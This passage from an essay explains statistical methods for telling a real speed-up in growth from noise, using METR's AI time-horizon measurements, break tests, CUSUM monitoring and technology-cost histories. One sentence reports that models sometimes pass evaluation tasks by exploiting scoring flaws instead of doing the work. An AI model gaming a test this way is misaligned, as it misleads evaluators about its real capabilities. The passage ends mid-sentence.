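h = t·(p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

Take β as 0.6, which makes the 50 per cent horizon about ten times the 80 per cent one, roughly as in METR's figures for Opus 4.6. If a fitted curve passes through the success rates below on eight-hour tasks, it implies these horizons:

| Success on eight-hour tasks | Implied 50% horizon |
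|---|---|
| 60% | 16 hours |
| 70% | 33 hours |
| 80% | 81 hours |
| 90% | 312 hours |

Ten percentage points on 31 long tasks is about three tasks. METR fits its curve to the whole suite, so three tasks would affect the result less directly than that suggests, but near the suite's ceiling a small change in scores still produces a large change in the estimated hours. Cotra, who works at METR, gives the 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings.

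In a March note, METR tested other reasonable choices on the same model. Leaving out publicly available tasks lowers its horizon from 12 hours to just over 7, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning tasks on which it did very well. Capping all task lengths at eight hours lowers recent models' horizons by 10 to 15 per cent. Counting every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success improves the model's record, yet lowers its horizon from 12 hours to 9, because the curve no longer has to fit a few failures on easy tasks. METR also warns that its length estimates for the longest tasks are probably too high, since the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for this might lower the leading horizons by another 30 per cent, though METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60 per cent.

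In May 2026, METR added a notice to its measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, saying that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite. METR also warns readers not to treat the page as a complete record. A copy from that summer listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a measurement.

Models sometimes pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. According to the same page, METR uses software and staff to flag suspicious runs, and several reviewers then decide how to score them. Because there are so few long tasks, a handful of these decisions could change a leading model's horizon a lot. In the table above, the 33-hour and 81-hour horizons differ by about three tasks.

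None of this casts much doubt on the long rise. Even the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval, 5.3 hours, is more than six doublings above GPT-4. In a January note (METR, 2026), one of the original time-horizon paper's main authors stands by the core results but says that many people overstate the precision of the measurements. The chart can support a claim about three years of progress even if it is too imprecise to show whether the pace changed last spring.

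### Equal jumps that are not equal gains

A chart with accurate points can still mislead if its units don't mean the same thing everywhere. METR's formula assumes that every doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), using METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated each system's ability and each task's difficulty from the pattern of passes and failures, and used a flexible curve to model how difficulty rises with the time humans need to complete a task.

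The curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which means that a half-hour task is barely harder for an AI system than a two-minute one. A rise in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold and cover the same height on METR's chart.

This can create a false change of pace. Write x for the logarithm of the horizon, a for the system's ability on the scale of task difficulty, and f for the curve that converts log human time into difficulty. The horizon is where f(x) = a, so

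rate at which x rises = (rate at which a rises)/(slope of f at x)

Steady gains in ability make the horizon grow three times as fast where the slope of f is a third of its usual value. A series that crosses this flatter stretch would speed up and then return to its old pace, even though the systems improved at a steady rate throughout.

The new method beat METR's approach on all 12 of Nguyen and Fithian's measures of how well each predicted results on task families left out of the fit. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4-era models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the flat stretch cannot explain an apparent acceleration in 2026. The flat stretch matters more for comparisons that start with GPT-4, because the early part of such a series passes through it.

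Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential rise. Their method does not use the models' release dates, and they describe the observed growth as entirely empirical. They found that their ability scores, once rescaled to fit METR's scale, almost reproduce METR's chart. METR's points may therefore track ability well even where they are a poor measure of the task lengths that models can handle.

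### The suite of November 2026

METR published newer measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that the update adds tasks far longer than the old ones and finds that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the claims that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

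A working week is about 40 hours, well beyond the longest task in the old suite, so the new tasks were badly needed. But they again raise the question of whether changing the tasks has changed the measurements. If the earlier points come from the old suite and the latest from the new one, a bend where they meet could come from the tasks, as part of the steepening did in January. Measuring the same models on both suites would again show whether it does. Nguyen and Fithian add a second check, which is whether difficulty keeps rising in a straight line beyond 30 hours, which isn't guaranteed. Another flat stretch there would make the horizon rise rapidly, and a steep one would make it seem to stall.

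For the update, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, a task that a program cannot mark. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Growth on tasks with checkable answers, however well METR measures it, may therefore be a poor guide to growth in work of this kind.

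## How long it takes to tell a faster growth rate from noise

If the newest points pass these checks and still lie above the old trend, growth may have sped up, or noise may have pushed several points up by chance. Only more data can distinguish the two, but analysts can estimate in advance how much they will need.

In the earlier example of a break, the doubling time drops from six months to four, so the growth rate rises from 2 doublings a year to 3. The data are quarterly, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, so about a third of the points miss the true value by more than a factor of 1.4. One quarter after the change, the true value is only 0.25 doublings above the old trend, which is half the size of a typical error, and after a year it is one doubling above.

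### Two waiting times

In the easiest case, the analyst knows the old trend exactly and knows when the change happened. Let d be a point's height above the old trend, in doublings, and t its time since the change, in years. If growth has sped up by δ doublings a year, then d = δt + e, where e is the noise. Least squares picks the δ that makes the sum of (d − δt)² as small as possible:

estimated δ = Σtd/Σt²

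The sums run over the points since the change. Putting δt + e in place of d shows that the estimate is off by Σte/Σt². If the errors are independent and have standard deviation σ, the variance of that miss is σ²Σt²/(Σt²)², or σ²/Σt². For n quarterly points this gives

standard error = σ/√(Σt²) = σ·√(96/(n(n + 1)(2n + 1)))

This formula assumes that the new line starts exactly where the old one ended, so a one-time jump in level can be mistaken for faster growth. If the series jumps by one doubling and then continues at its old rate, the formula gives a spurious increase of 1.33 doublings a year after four quarters, which is larger than the real change in the example.

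To guard against this, the analyst can fit the new line on its own, with a free starting height c, so that d = c + δt + e. Whatever the slope, the best-fitting line passes through the average point. Only the distances of the dates from their own average t̄ then help to fix the slope:

standard error = σ/√(Σ(t − t̄)²) = σ·√(192/(n(n² − 1)))

At the usual 5 per cent significance level, the analyst declares a change when the estimate of δ is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The estimate varies around the true δ, so to detect a change 80 per cent of the time, the true δ must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Here δ is 1, so the standard error has to fall to 0.36.

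| Quarters since the change | Standard error, starting point known | Chance of detection | Standard error, line fitted on its own | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 20% | 2.83 | 6% |
| 3 | 0.53 | 46% | 1.41 | 11% |
| 4 | 0.37 | 78% | 0.89 | 20% |
| 5 | 0.27 | 96% | 0.63 | 35% |
| 6 | 0.21 | over 99% | 0.48 | 55% |
| 7 | 0.17 | over 99% | 0.38 | 75% |
| 8 | 0.14 | over 99% | 0.31 | 90% |

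If the starting point is known, four quarters give just under an 80 per cent chance of telling the faster growth rate from noise, so the wait is about five quarters. It rises to about eight if the starting point is unknown.

By the time the change can be detected, the quantity is far above its old trend. If it stood at 16 on the day of the change, it reaches 215 after five quarters, compared with 91 on the old trend, and 1,024 after eight quarters, compared with 256. A larger change can be detected sooner, but by then the series is further above its old trend. If the rate rises from 2 to 4 doublings a year, the first method needs only three quarters, but the series is already 1.5 doublings above its old trend, compared with 1.25 after five quarters in the original example.

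Both methods also assume that the analyst knows the old growth rate. Estimating it from 20 earlier quarters adds a standard error of only 0.08. With eight earlier quarters, the old rate is as uncertain as the new one, and the chance of detection after eight new quarters drops from 90 per cent to 63 per cent. An analyst who chose the date of the change because the points looked high from then on needs an even stricter test.

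### What cleaner data would buy

When n is large, the first formula is close to σ·√(48/n³) and the second to σ·√(192/n³). Setting δ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

quarters needed ≈ 7.2·(σ/δ)^(2/3) with a known starting point

quarters needed ≈ 11.5·(σ/δ)^(2/3) with the line fitted on its own

The wait is proportional to the noise raised to the power 2/3. Halving the noise therefore shortens the wait by only 37 per cent, from eight quarters to five in the example. Halving the wait requires cutting the noise by about 65 per cent. Each extra quarter both adds a data point and lets the two lines drift further apart, so doubling the wait improves detection more than halving the noise does.

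The power of 2/3 is familiar in environmental science, where researchers have to decide how long to run a monitoring station. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, give a formula for monthly data and a 90 per cent chance of detection:

years needed = [(3.3·σ/trend)·√((1 + φ)/(1 − φ))]^(2/3)

φ is the correlation between the noise in one month and the next. If monthly noise is independent and 10 per cent, detecting a trend of half a per cent a year takes 16.3 years. With noise of 5 per cent it takes 10.3 years, again 37 per cent less.

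Correlation between successive errors lengthens the wait because a run of high readings can look like a trend. With φ at 0.5, the wait rises from 16.3 years to 23.4. Correlation also reduces the benefit of more frequent data. Switching the worked example from quarterly to monthly figures, with the same noise in each, would cut the wait by 31 per cent if the monthly errors were independent. The gain is smaller when the same faulty estimate feeds into several months in a row, as often happens.

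Weatherhead and colleagues also calculate how much a change of instruments delays detection. A level shift of unknown size halfway through the record lengthens the wait by a factor of up to 1.59, which is the cube root of four and the same factor that separates 7.2 from 11.5 above. A change of measuring method, such as METR's new task suite, can therefore delay detection considerably even when analysts know its date, unless they have enough measurements under both methods to determine the size of the shift.

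The waiting time is itself an estimate. For one ozone series, the formula gives about 14 years, but if researchers had only two years of data to estimate φ, the 95 per cent interval would run from 9 to 20 years.

### When shocks persist

So far the noise has been measurement error, and an error in one quarter has had no effect on the next. Many shocks last. A chip factory that opens a quarter early raises the total stock of chips in every later quarter as well. The simplest model of this is a random walk with drift:

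y(now) = y(last quarter) + μ + shock

Here y is the logarithm of the quantity, and the drift μ is the quantity's underlying growth per quarter. Each shock permanently shifts y.

The average growth per quarter over n quarters is the total rise divided by n, which equals μ plus the average of the n shocks. If the shocks are independent with standard deviation K, the standard error of this average is K/√n per quarter, or 4K/√n per year. When K is 0.25 doublings, the standard error is 1/√n doublings per year. To detect an increase of one doubling per year, √n has to reach 2.8, which takes 7.84 quarters, or about two years.

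Monthly figures don't shorten this wait, because the values between the first and last cancel out of the estimate. Halving the size of the shocks would cut the wait from eight quarters to two, but better measurement can't do that, since the shocks are real events. If growth sped up by half a doubling a year instead of a whole one, confirming it would take eight years instead of two.

Persistent shocks are easy to mistake for scatter. Five points in a row above the old trend are five pieces of evidence if the errors are independent, but in a random walk one large shock can put all five there. Suppose the growth rate has not changed, and an analyst applies the first method above, which assumes a scatter of 0.5 doublings, to a random walk with shocks of 0.25 doublings. After five quarters, the analyst will wrongly report a change about 26 per cent of the time, instead of the intended 5 per cent.

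The correlation between successive quarterly growth figures helps show which kind of noise is present. A measurement that is too high raises measured growth in its own quarter and lowers it in the next, so pure measurement error produces a correlation of −0.5. The correlation is zero for a pure random walk. Real series usually contain both kinds of noise, and a short record gives only a rough estimate of the mix.

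### How steady technologies have been

The random walk describes the history of many technologies well. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly cost data for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer and industrial chemicals, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each past date, they estimated the drift from the five yearly changes before it and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. They then had 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

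For a random walk, theory gives the average squared error of such a forecast as

K²·(τ + τ²/m)

where τ is how far ahead the forecast looks and m is the number of past changes used to estimate the drift. The first term comes from future shocks, and the second from the error in the estimated drift. Applied to the worked example, the formula shows how little detection settles. An analyst who has just spent eight quarters establishing the faster rate, and who uses those eight quarters to forecast the next eight, has a typical error of one whole doubling. Half of the squared error comes from each term.

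Forecast errors in the historical data grew with τ much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as a plain random walk implies. Farmer and Lafond matched them by assuming that neighbouring shocks were positively correlated, so that a good year tended to follow a good year. Part of that correlation may come from using yearly averages. If the quarterly shocks in the worked example were correlated as strongly, the wait would rise from eight quarters to about fifteen.

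Their estimates also show how much the wait differs between technologies. The table gives the years of data needed to detect a doubling of each technology's rate of improvement, calculated from these estimates using the random-walk formula without the correlation.

| Technology | Times its cost halved per year | Typical yearly shock, as a share of a year's progress | Years to detect a doubled rate |
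|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.72 | 0.48 | 2 |
| Hard disks | 0.84 | 0.55 | 3 |
| DRAM memory chips | 0.65 | 0.84 | 6 |
| DNA sequencing | 1.21 | 0.99 | 8 |
| Solar panels | 0.14 | 1.50 | 18 |

The noise in the worked example is within the range of real technologies. Its four independent quarterly shocks of 0.25 doublings combine to a yearly shock of 0.5, close to DRAM's yearly shocks of about 0.55. Faster-improving technologies tended to have larger shocks.

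Breaks occurred in several of these series. Farmer and Lafond did not model them separately, but the forecast errors include their effect, and they were neither large nor common enough to ruin the forecasts. The forecasts improved with more history, up to the 16 yearly changes they tested. If growth rates had changed often, old data would have done more harm. A long-run rate therefore deserves considerable weight when a few recent points disagree with it.

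When a trend over time agrees with Wright's law, which relates a technology's cost to cumulative production instead of time, the agreement is only weak confirmation. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts from the two methods usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

### Forecasting before the answer is in

Planners can't wait two years for a test to reach significance, but they can use Bayes' rule to forecast in the meantime. They start with a prior, the probability they assigned to a change in the growth rate before seeing the new data, and update it with each data point.

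Take the worked example with measurement scatter, and let the prior be 10 per cent. The odds on the faster rate are then 1 to 9. Each new point multiplies those odds by how much more likely it is under the faster rate than under the old one. With normally distributed noise, the likelihood of a point is proportional to exp(−miss²/(2σ²)), where the miss is its distance from the predicted line. Suppose every new point lands exactly on the faster line. The miss is then zero under the faster rate and d under the old one, and the odds grow by a factor of

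exp(Σd²/(2σ²))

The first quarter, with d at 0.25, contributes a factor of only 1.13, which raises the probability to 11 per cent. After four quarters the total factor is 42.5. The table also shows the forecast for two years after the change, when the series will have reached 256 at the old rate or 1,024 at the new one. Each forecast is the average of these two values, weighted by their current probabilities. The last column gives the probability calculated on the assumption that the same path is a random walk with quarterly shocks of 0.25.

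| Quarters of new data | Probability of the faster rate, measurement scatter | Weighted forecast | Probability of the faster rate, random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 333 | 10% |
| 1 | 11% | 342 | 15% |
| 2 | 17% | 388 | 23% |
| 3 | 39% | 556 | 33% |
| 4 | 83% | 890 | 45% |

When the data scatter around a trend line, evidence of faster growth builds slowly at first and then quickly, because the gap between the old and new trend lines widens. In a random walk, each quarter of data multiplies the odds that growth has sped up by the same factor, 1.65, and the probability reaches 86 per cent only after two years.

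Real points won't land exactly on the line. If the faster rate is true, chance variation of one standard deviation either way could put the probability in the scatter column anywhere from 23 to 99 per cent after four quarters. The probability also depends on the prior. After four quarters of points exactly on the line, someone who first gave the faster rate a 1 per cent chance would give it 30 per cent, and someone who started at 50 per cent would give it 98.

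The weighted forecast is an average, and the series is unlikely to end up near it. At three quarters the forecast is 556, but the underlying value will be close to 256 or close to 1,024. A company that must order equipment should consider both cases and the cost of being wrong in each. The average also becomes more sensitive to the unlikely case as the forecast extends further ahead. After five years the faster series would be 32 times as high as the slower one. If the faster series had a 10 per cent probability, it would account for nearly four fifths of the average.

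If the noise is a random walk, its shocks last, so a forecast should start from the latest value whether it assumes the old growth rate or the faster one. If the noise is measurement scatter, a forecast that assumes the old rate should start from the old trend line and treat the recent excess as error.

### Where a prior can come from

A prior of 10 per cent for a change on a particular date is fairly high. If a series changed its growth rate once every ten years on average, the chance of a change would be about 2.5 per cent in any given quarter and about 10 per cent over the whole of the past year.

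Historical data give some idea of how often progress departs from its trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated to 2020) looked for sudden jumps in 38 trends, including ship size, bridge spans, explosives and the speed of Atlantic crossings. It measured each jump by how many years the earlier trend would have taken to make the same progress. It found at least one clear jump worth a century or more in 12 of the 38 trends (32 per cent). Nuclear weapons, for example, were worth about 7,000 years of progress in energy released per weight of explosive.

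That 32 per cent is the chance of finding a jump somewhere in a trend's recorded history, which may run for centuries. The chance in any one year is far lower, since the average trend had about one large, clear jump per thousand years. Such jumps made up 1.4 per cent of new data points. The researchers had also picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat their figures as a loose upper bound.

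People disagree about how to correct for that selection. A comment on *A prior for technological discontinuities*, written from the AI Impacts side, points out that the answer depends on what one counts. A broad category such as robotics contains many technologies, so it can easily include one jump even if most of them progressed smoothly.

Ten years' progress, the smallest jump that AI Impacts counts, is also very large in a fast-growing series. It would multiply the worked example by about a million, whereas the change from 2 to 3 doublings a year puts the series only one year ahead of its old trend after two years. A study that looks for jumps of a century's progress provides almost no evidence about how common such modest breaks are.

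AI Impacts describes lasting changes of pace in four of the areas it studied, although it did not count them systematically. The doubling time of European book production fell from 104 years to 43 shortly after the invention of the printing press. Before the Fairey Delta 2's flight in 1956, airspeed records rose by 16 miles per hour each year, and afterwards they rose by 129. The pace also picked up for land speed records and for the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts. In several of these cases, a jump came at about the same time as the change of pace, so there is reason to be wary of any test that assumes the new trend line starts where the old one ended.

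A known cause can justify a higher prior than any of these counts, and it may suggest how long the change will last. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast based on METR's January figures, puts growth in the time horizon at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up a sizable fraction of spending on compute. If that is right, an analyst who correctly detects the faster rate but extrapolates it for years will overestimate growth.

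### Cotra's forecast for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra published a forecast of the longest time horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. The leading model then had a horizon of about 5 hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, and at that rate the longest would be somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. But growth seemed to have sped up recently, so Cotra raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours.

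She gave no explicit weights, but her median is close to what a weighted forecast produces. At a four-month doubling time, 5 hours becomes 40 in a year. Averaging that with the slower rate's 20 hours on a logarithmic scale, with about a quarter of the weight on the faster rate, gives 24 hours.

Within weeks METR had estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Cotra now thought her forecast had been much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. The higher starting point explains only part of this revision, because she had also raised her estimate of the growth rate. If the horizon doubled every six months from 12 hours in February, it would reach about 38 hours ten months later, still inside her January range. To reach 100 hours in that time, it would have to double every 3.3 months.

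The 12-hour estimate alone could not have justified that. In the two and a half months between the last two models, growth at 2 doublings a year would have taken the horizon from 5 hours to 6.7, and growth at 3 doublings a year to 7.7. These predictions differ by a fifth of a doubling, while METR's wide interval for the new model implies a standard error of about 0.9 doublings. By the method above, an estimate of 12 hours multiplies the odds on the faster rate by about 1.2, which raises a probability of 25 per cent to 29 per cent.

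Lee (2026) likewise concluded in April, in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, that the apparent acceleration might be real or a statistical artefact.

Cotra did not take the number literally and relied on other evidence. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. Outside the suite, AI agents had written an imperfect web browser and an imperfect C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. Such results make a low horizon less plausible, but they are weaker evidence about the growth rate, because they show what agents could do in February and not how fast they were improving.

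She also had a reason to expect faster growth. Most month-long projects break down into shorter pieces, so agents that can handle 80-hour tasks might be able to keep working on projects of almost any size. The horizon would then grow superexponentially. She doubted this would work completely, since splitting up a six-month project well might itself take two months.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reached a similar conclusion more gradually. Its author found Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 well above expectations but changed the forecast little, because some models are bound to be large jumps. The author revised it more when Opus 4.6 beat expectations again. This is sensible if shocks persist, because the first surprise had already raised the level from which the author was forecasting, so the second was new evidence about the growth rate.

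If the press reports about the November update by Kinniment and colleagues mean that the 50 per cent horizon was near 40 hours, then with about six weeks of the year left it was at the top of Cotra's January range and well below 100 hours. The comparison is loose because the tasks changed.

The faster pace may also be confined to benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's internal data that the length of real work its systems complete with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The gap in length may well be real, but four months is a short time to measure a growth rate. Establishing that growth is slow takes enough time for the noise to average out, as it does for fast growth.

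## Testing for a break when its date is not known in advance

The waiting times above apply when the analyst knows in advance when growth may have changed, such as when a new law takes effect or a factory opens. More often, someone notices that recent points look high, picks the quarter where the rise seems to begin, and tests for a change there. An ordinary significance test used this way finds far too many breaks.

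### A date fixed beforehand

In 1960, the economist Gregory Chow proposed what is now the standard test for a break at a known date. It compares one model for the whole series with separate models for the periods before and after the date.

1. Choose the date without looking at the data.
2. Fit one model to the whole series, square each point's distance from it, and add up the squares. Call the total S₀.
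3. Fit the same kind of model separately to each period and add up the squares again. Call this total S₁.
4. Calculate F = ((S₀ − S₁)/k)/(S₁/(n − 2k)), where n is the number of points and k is the number of parameters in the model.

Two models always fit at least as well as one, so S₁ is never larger than S₀. F measures the improvement per extra parameter relative to the remaining noise. If nothing changed, F is usually near 1, and in a long series with one parameter it exceeds 3.84 only 5 per cent of the time.

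The simplest model is a constant growth rate, which has one parameter. Suppose an analyst has 24 quarters of growth figures. The first 16 average 0.50 doublings a quarter and the last eight average 0.75, and single quarters scatter around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.25. These are the two growth rates and the persistent shocks of the earlier example. S₁ is then 22 × 0.25², or 1.375. A single average for all 24 quarters raises the total to 1.708, so

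F = 0.333/(1.375/22) = 5.33

With 24 points, the 5 per cent cutoff is 4.30 instead of 3.84. An analyst who had fixed the date beforehand could report a break. That conclusion also assumes that the noise in one quarter is independent of the noise in the next, and that the scatter is the same before and after the date.

### Searching for the date

An analyst who picks the date from the chart has in effect tried every date and kept the one with the strongest evidence of a break. If 20 tests were independent and each had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64 per cent. Tests of neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the actual chance is lower. Even so, in a long series with perfectly steady growth, the largest test statistic exceeds 3.84, the 5 per cent critical value for a date chosen in advance, about 40 per cent of the time.

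The econometrician Donald Andrews worked out the correct cutoffs in 1993. His supremum test calculates F for every admissible date and takes the largest value. For one parameter, if the search leaves out the first and last 15 per cent of the data, that value has to exceed 8.68 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. (Andrews's original table gave 8.85, which he corrected in 2003.) The 5.33 in the example is well below this cutoff, so the break in the 24 figures is significant only if the date came from outside the data rather than from the chart.

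When the break date is not known in advance, the cutoff rises from 1.96 to 2.95 standard errors. With persistent shocks, the higher cutoff lengthens the wait for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a break from about eight quarters to roughly fourteen.

The test leaves out the ends of the series because a segment of two or three points can have an extreme average by chance, so with 24 quarters it cannot find a change that began in the last three. Andrews's cutoffs apply to average growth, not to the slope of a line drawn through the values themselves. For a slope, analysts usually simulate thousands of series with the same noise but no break, run the full search on each, and set the cutoff at the result that only 5 per cent of them exceed.

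### Several breaks

A search for a single break can fail when there are two. If growth speeds up and later returns to its old rate, no single date divides the series into a slow part and a fast part. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron published a method for such cases in 1998. For a given number of breaks, it finds the dates that minimize the sum of squared errors. Trying every combination of dates from scratch would be slow, but 24 quarters contain only 300 unbroken stretches, so a computer can fit each stretch once and use the stored results to find the best division.

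Every added break improves the fit, so the number of breaks needs its own test. Bai and Perron compare no break with one, then one with two, and stop when the next break improves the fit no more than searching many dates would by chance. Two opposite changes can mask each other in the first comparison, so Bai and Perron also provide a test of no breaks against several. Their method can allow for correlated noise and for different amounts of scatter in different segments, but a short series gives poor estimates of either.

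Segmented regression works with the values instead of the growth figures and fits straight lines that change slope at the breaks. Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024), in *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, used it on temperature records and chose the number of breaks with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). The best model is the one with the lowest value of

−2·ln L + p·ln N

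L is the likelihood, which measures how probable the data are under the fitted model, p is the number of parameters and N is the number of points. If the lines must meet, each break adds two parameters: its date and a new slope. For 54 yearly values, ln N is about 4, so a break has to lower −2·ln L by about 8. With independent noise, this means reducing the sum of squared residuals by about 14 per cent.

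If the lines don't have to meet, each break also adds a jump, and the required reduction rises to about 20 per cent. This version can detect a jump in level, but it also tends to overestimate changes of trend. The BIC doesn't guarantee a 5 per cent false-alarm rate in either version, so analysts often combine it with a significance test.

### Why correlated noise produces false breaks

All these methods compare a possible break with the noise, so they can give wrong results if the noise is described incorrectly. The usual simple model of correlated noise is the first-order autoregression, in which each error is φ times the previous error plus a new random term. When φ is 0.6, the average of a long stretch has (1 + φ)/(1 − φ) = 4 times the variance it would have with independent errors, so the true standard error is twice what an analyst who assumes independence would calculate. Even a test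 at a fixed date will then report a false change about a third of the time, and a search over possible dates will do so more often.

Beaulieu and colleagues demonstrated this on HadCRUT, the global temperature record of the UK Met Office and the University of East Anglia. When they treated the errors as independent, the best fit had an acceleration in the 1970s, a new segment starting in 2000 and another acceleration in 2012. But the errors around that fit were strongly correlated, so the assumption of independence was wrong. Once they allowed for the correlation, they found no break after the 1970s. *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026) also concludes that the evidence for a surge after 1974 is not strong enough once the correlation is taken into account.

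Bai showed in 1998 that when the noise is a random walk, the extreme case of correlated noise, regressions tend to find a break near the middle of the data even when there is none. Testing the growth figures instead of the values avoids this, because the shocks to a random walk's growth are independent.

Overcorrecting for correlation can hide a real break. If growth speeds up and the analyst fits a single straight line, the points will lie above the line at both ends and below it in the middle. The errors will look correlated even if the underlying noise isn't, and an analyst who corrects for that correlation will treat part of the acceleration as noise. To guard against this, the analyst can estimate the correlation with and without a break in the model.

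### Why a late break is hardest to find

A break near the end of a series leaves only a short final segment, whose slope is very uncertain. Beaulieu and colleagues calculated how much the warming rate would have to increase for a search of the HadCRUT data since 1970 to detect the change. With data to 2024, the increase would have to be at least 75 per cent if it began in 2008, 84 per cent if it began in 2010 and 133 per cent if it began in 2015. The lowest threshold across all the data sets and start dates they examined was 55 per cent.

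Waiting helps most with recent breaks. If the data run to 2040, the increase needed to detect a break in 2010 falls from 84 to 39 per cent. For a break in 1990 it falls only from 67 to 55 per cent, because the old rate comes from the 20 years before 1990 and later data can't lengthen that period.

Their search also excludes the first and last 10 per cent of the years, so it cannot find a change in the last five years, however large. A smaller increase would be enough if the date came from an independent source, such as satellite measurements or a climate model, because the analyst could then use the ordinary cutoff.

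### Monitoring as new points arrive

Someone who follows a series for years can also search for a break without realising it. Repeating a 5 per cent test every quarter and stopping at the first significant result will eventually produce a false alarm. Monitoring methods use thresholds that account for this repeated testing.

The best known is the CUSUM chart, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954 for quality control in factories. It adds up small excesses over the old rate until the total is too large to ignore. In the running example, normal growth is 0.50 doublings a quarter and the analyst is watching for a rise to 0.75. Halfway between them is 0.625. Each quarter, the analyst adds the latest growth to the running total, subtracts 0.625, and resets the total to zero if it is negative:

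new total = max(0, old total + growth − 0.625)

Suppose growth really changes after quarter 4, and the alarm goes off when the total exceeds 0.75:

| Quarter | Growth (doublings) | Growth minus 0.625 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | −0.175 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.80 | +0.175 | 0.175 |
| 3 | 0.40 | −0.225 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.70 | +0.075 | 0.075 |
| 5 | 0.95 | +0.325 | 0.400 |
| 6 | 0.60 | −0.025 | 0.375 |
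| 7 | 0.85 | +0.225 | 0.600 |
| 8 | 0.55 | −0.075 | 0.525 |
| 9 | 0.95 | +0.325 | 0.850 |

The alarm comes in quarter 9, the fifth quarter of faster growth, even though the highest single figure is only 1.8 standard deviations above the old average. The estimated start of faster growth is the quarter after the total was last zero. The total was last zero in quarter 3, so the estimate is quarter 4, which is one quarter too early.

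A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms and a longer delay. With independent, normally distributed shocks of 0.25, a standard approximation gives these averages:

| Alarm threshold | Average time to a false alarm | Average delay after a real change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10 years | 4.4 quarters |
| 0.75 | 30 years | 6.4 quarters |
| 1.00 | 84 years | 8.3 quarters |

With a threshold that averages ten years between false alarms, someone who watches 40 such series can expect about four false alarms a year, and the series that set them off are the ones most likely to attract attention. The averages are also correct only if the analyst knows the old rate. If the true rate is 0.55 doublings a quarter instead of 0.50, the average time to a false alarm at the middle threshold drops from 30 years to 12.

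Bayesian online changepoint detection, which Ryan Adams and David MacKay described in 2007, gives probabilities instead of an alarm. It stores a probability for each possible number of quarters since the last break. When a new figure arrives, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule and moves a small share of the total (2.5 per cent a quarter, if breaks come once in ten years) to the possibility that a break has just happened.

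The result might be a 60 per cent probability that growth changed within the past year, with the remaining probability spread over earlier dates. If the noise model is wrong, these probabilities can be as misleading as a significance test.

### American productivity in the 1990s

American labour productivity, the output per hour of work, grew by an average of about 3 per cent a year until the mid-1960s, about 1.5 per cent in the 1970s and nearly 3 per cent again in the late 1990s. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) reports these averages and examines how long economists took to notice each change. The standard deviation of yearly growth is about as large as the changes.

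Most economists now date the speed-up to the middle of the 1990s. Edge and colleagues collected the long-run growth forecasts that three sources published at the start of each year, in per cent a year:

| Source | 1995 | 1997 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Council of Economic Advisers | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
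| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

In 1997, about two years into the speed-up, all three forecasts were level with those of 1995 or slightly lower. They were reasonable given the data published in early 1997, which put productivity growth in 1996 at only 0.7 per cent. By early 2000, statisticians had revised that figure to 2.7 per cent. No break test could have found the acceleration in the data available at the time.

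Edge and colleagues found that a simple rule reproduces the forecasts well:

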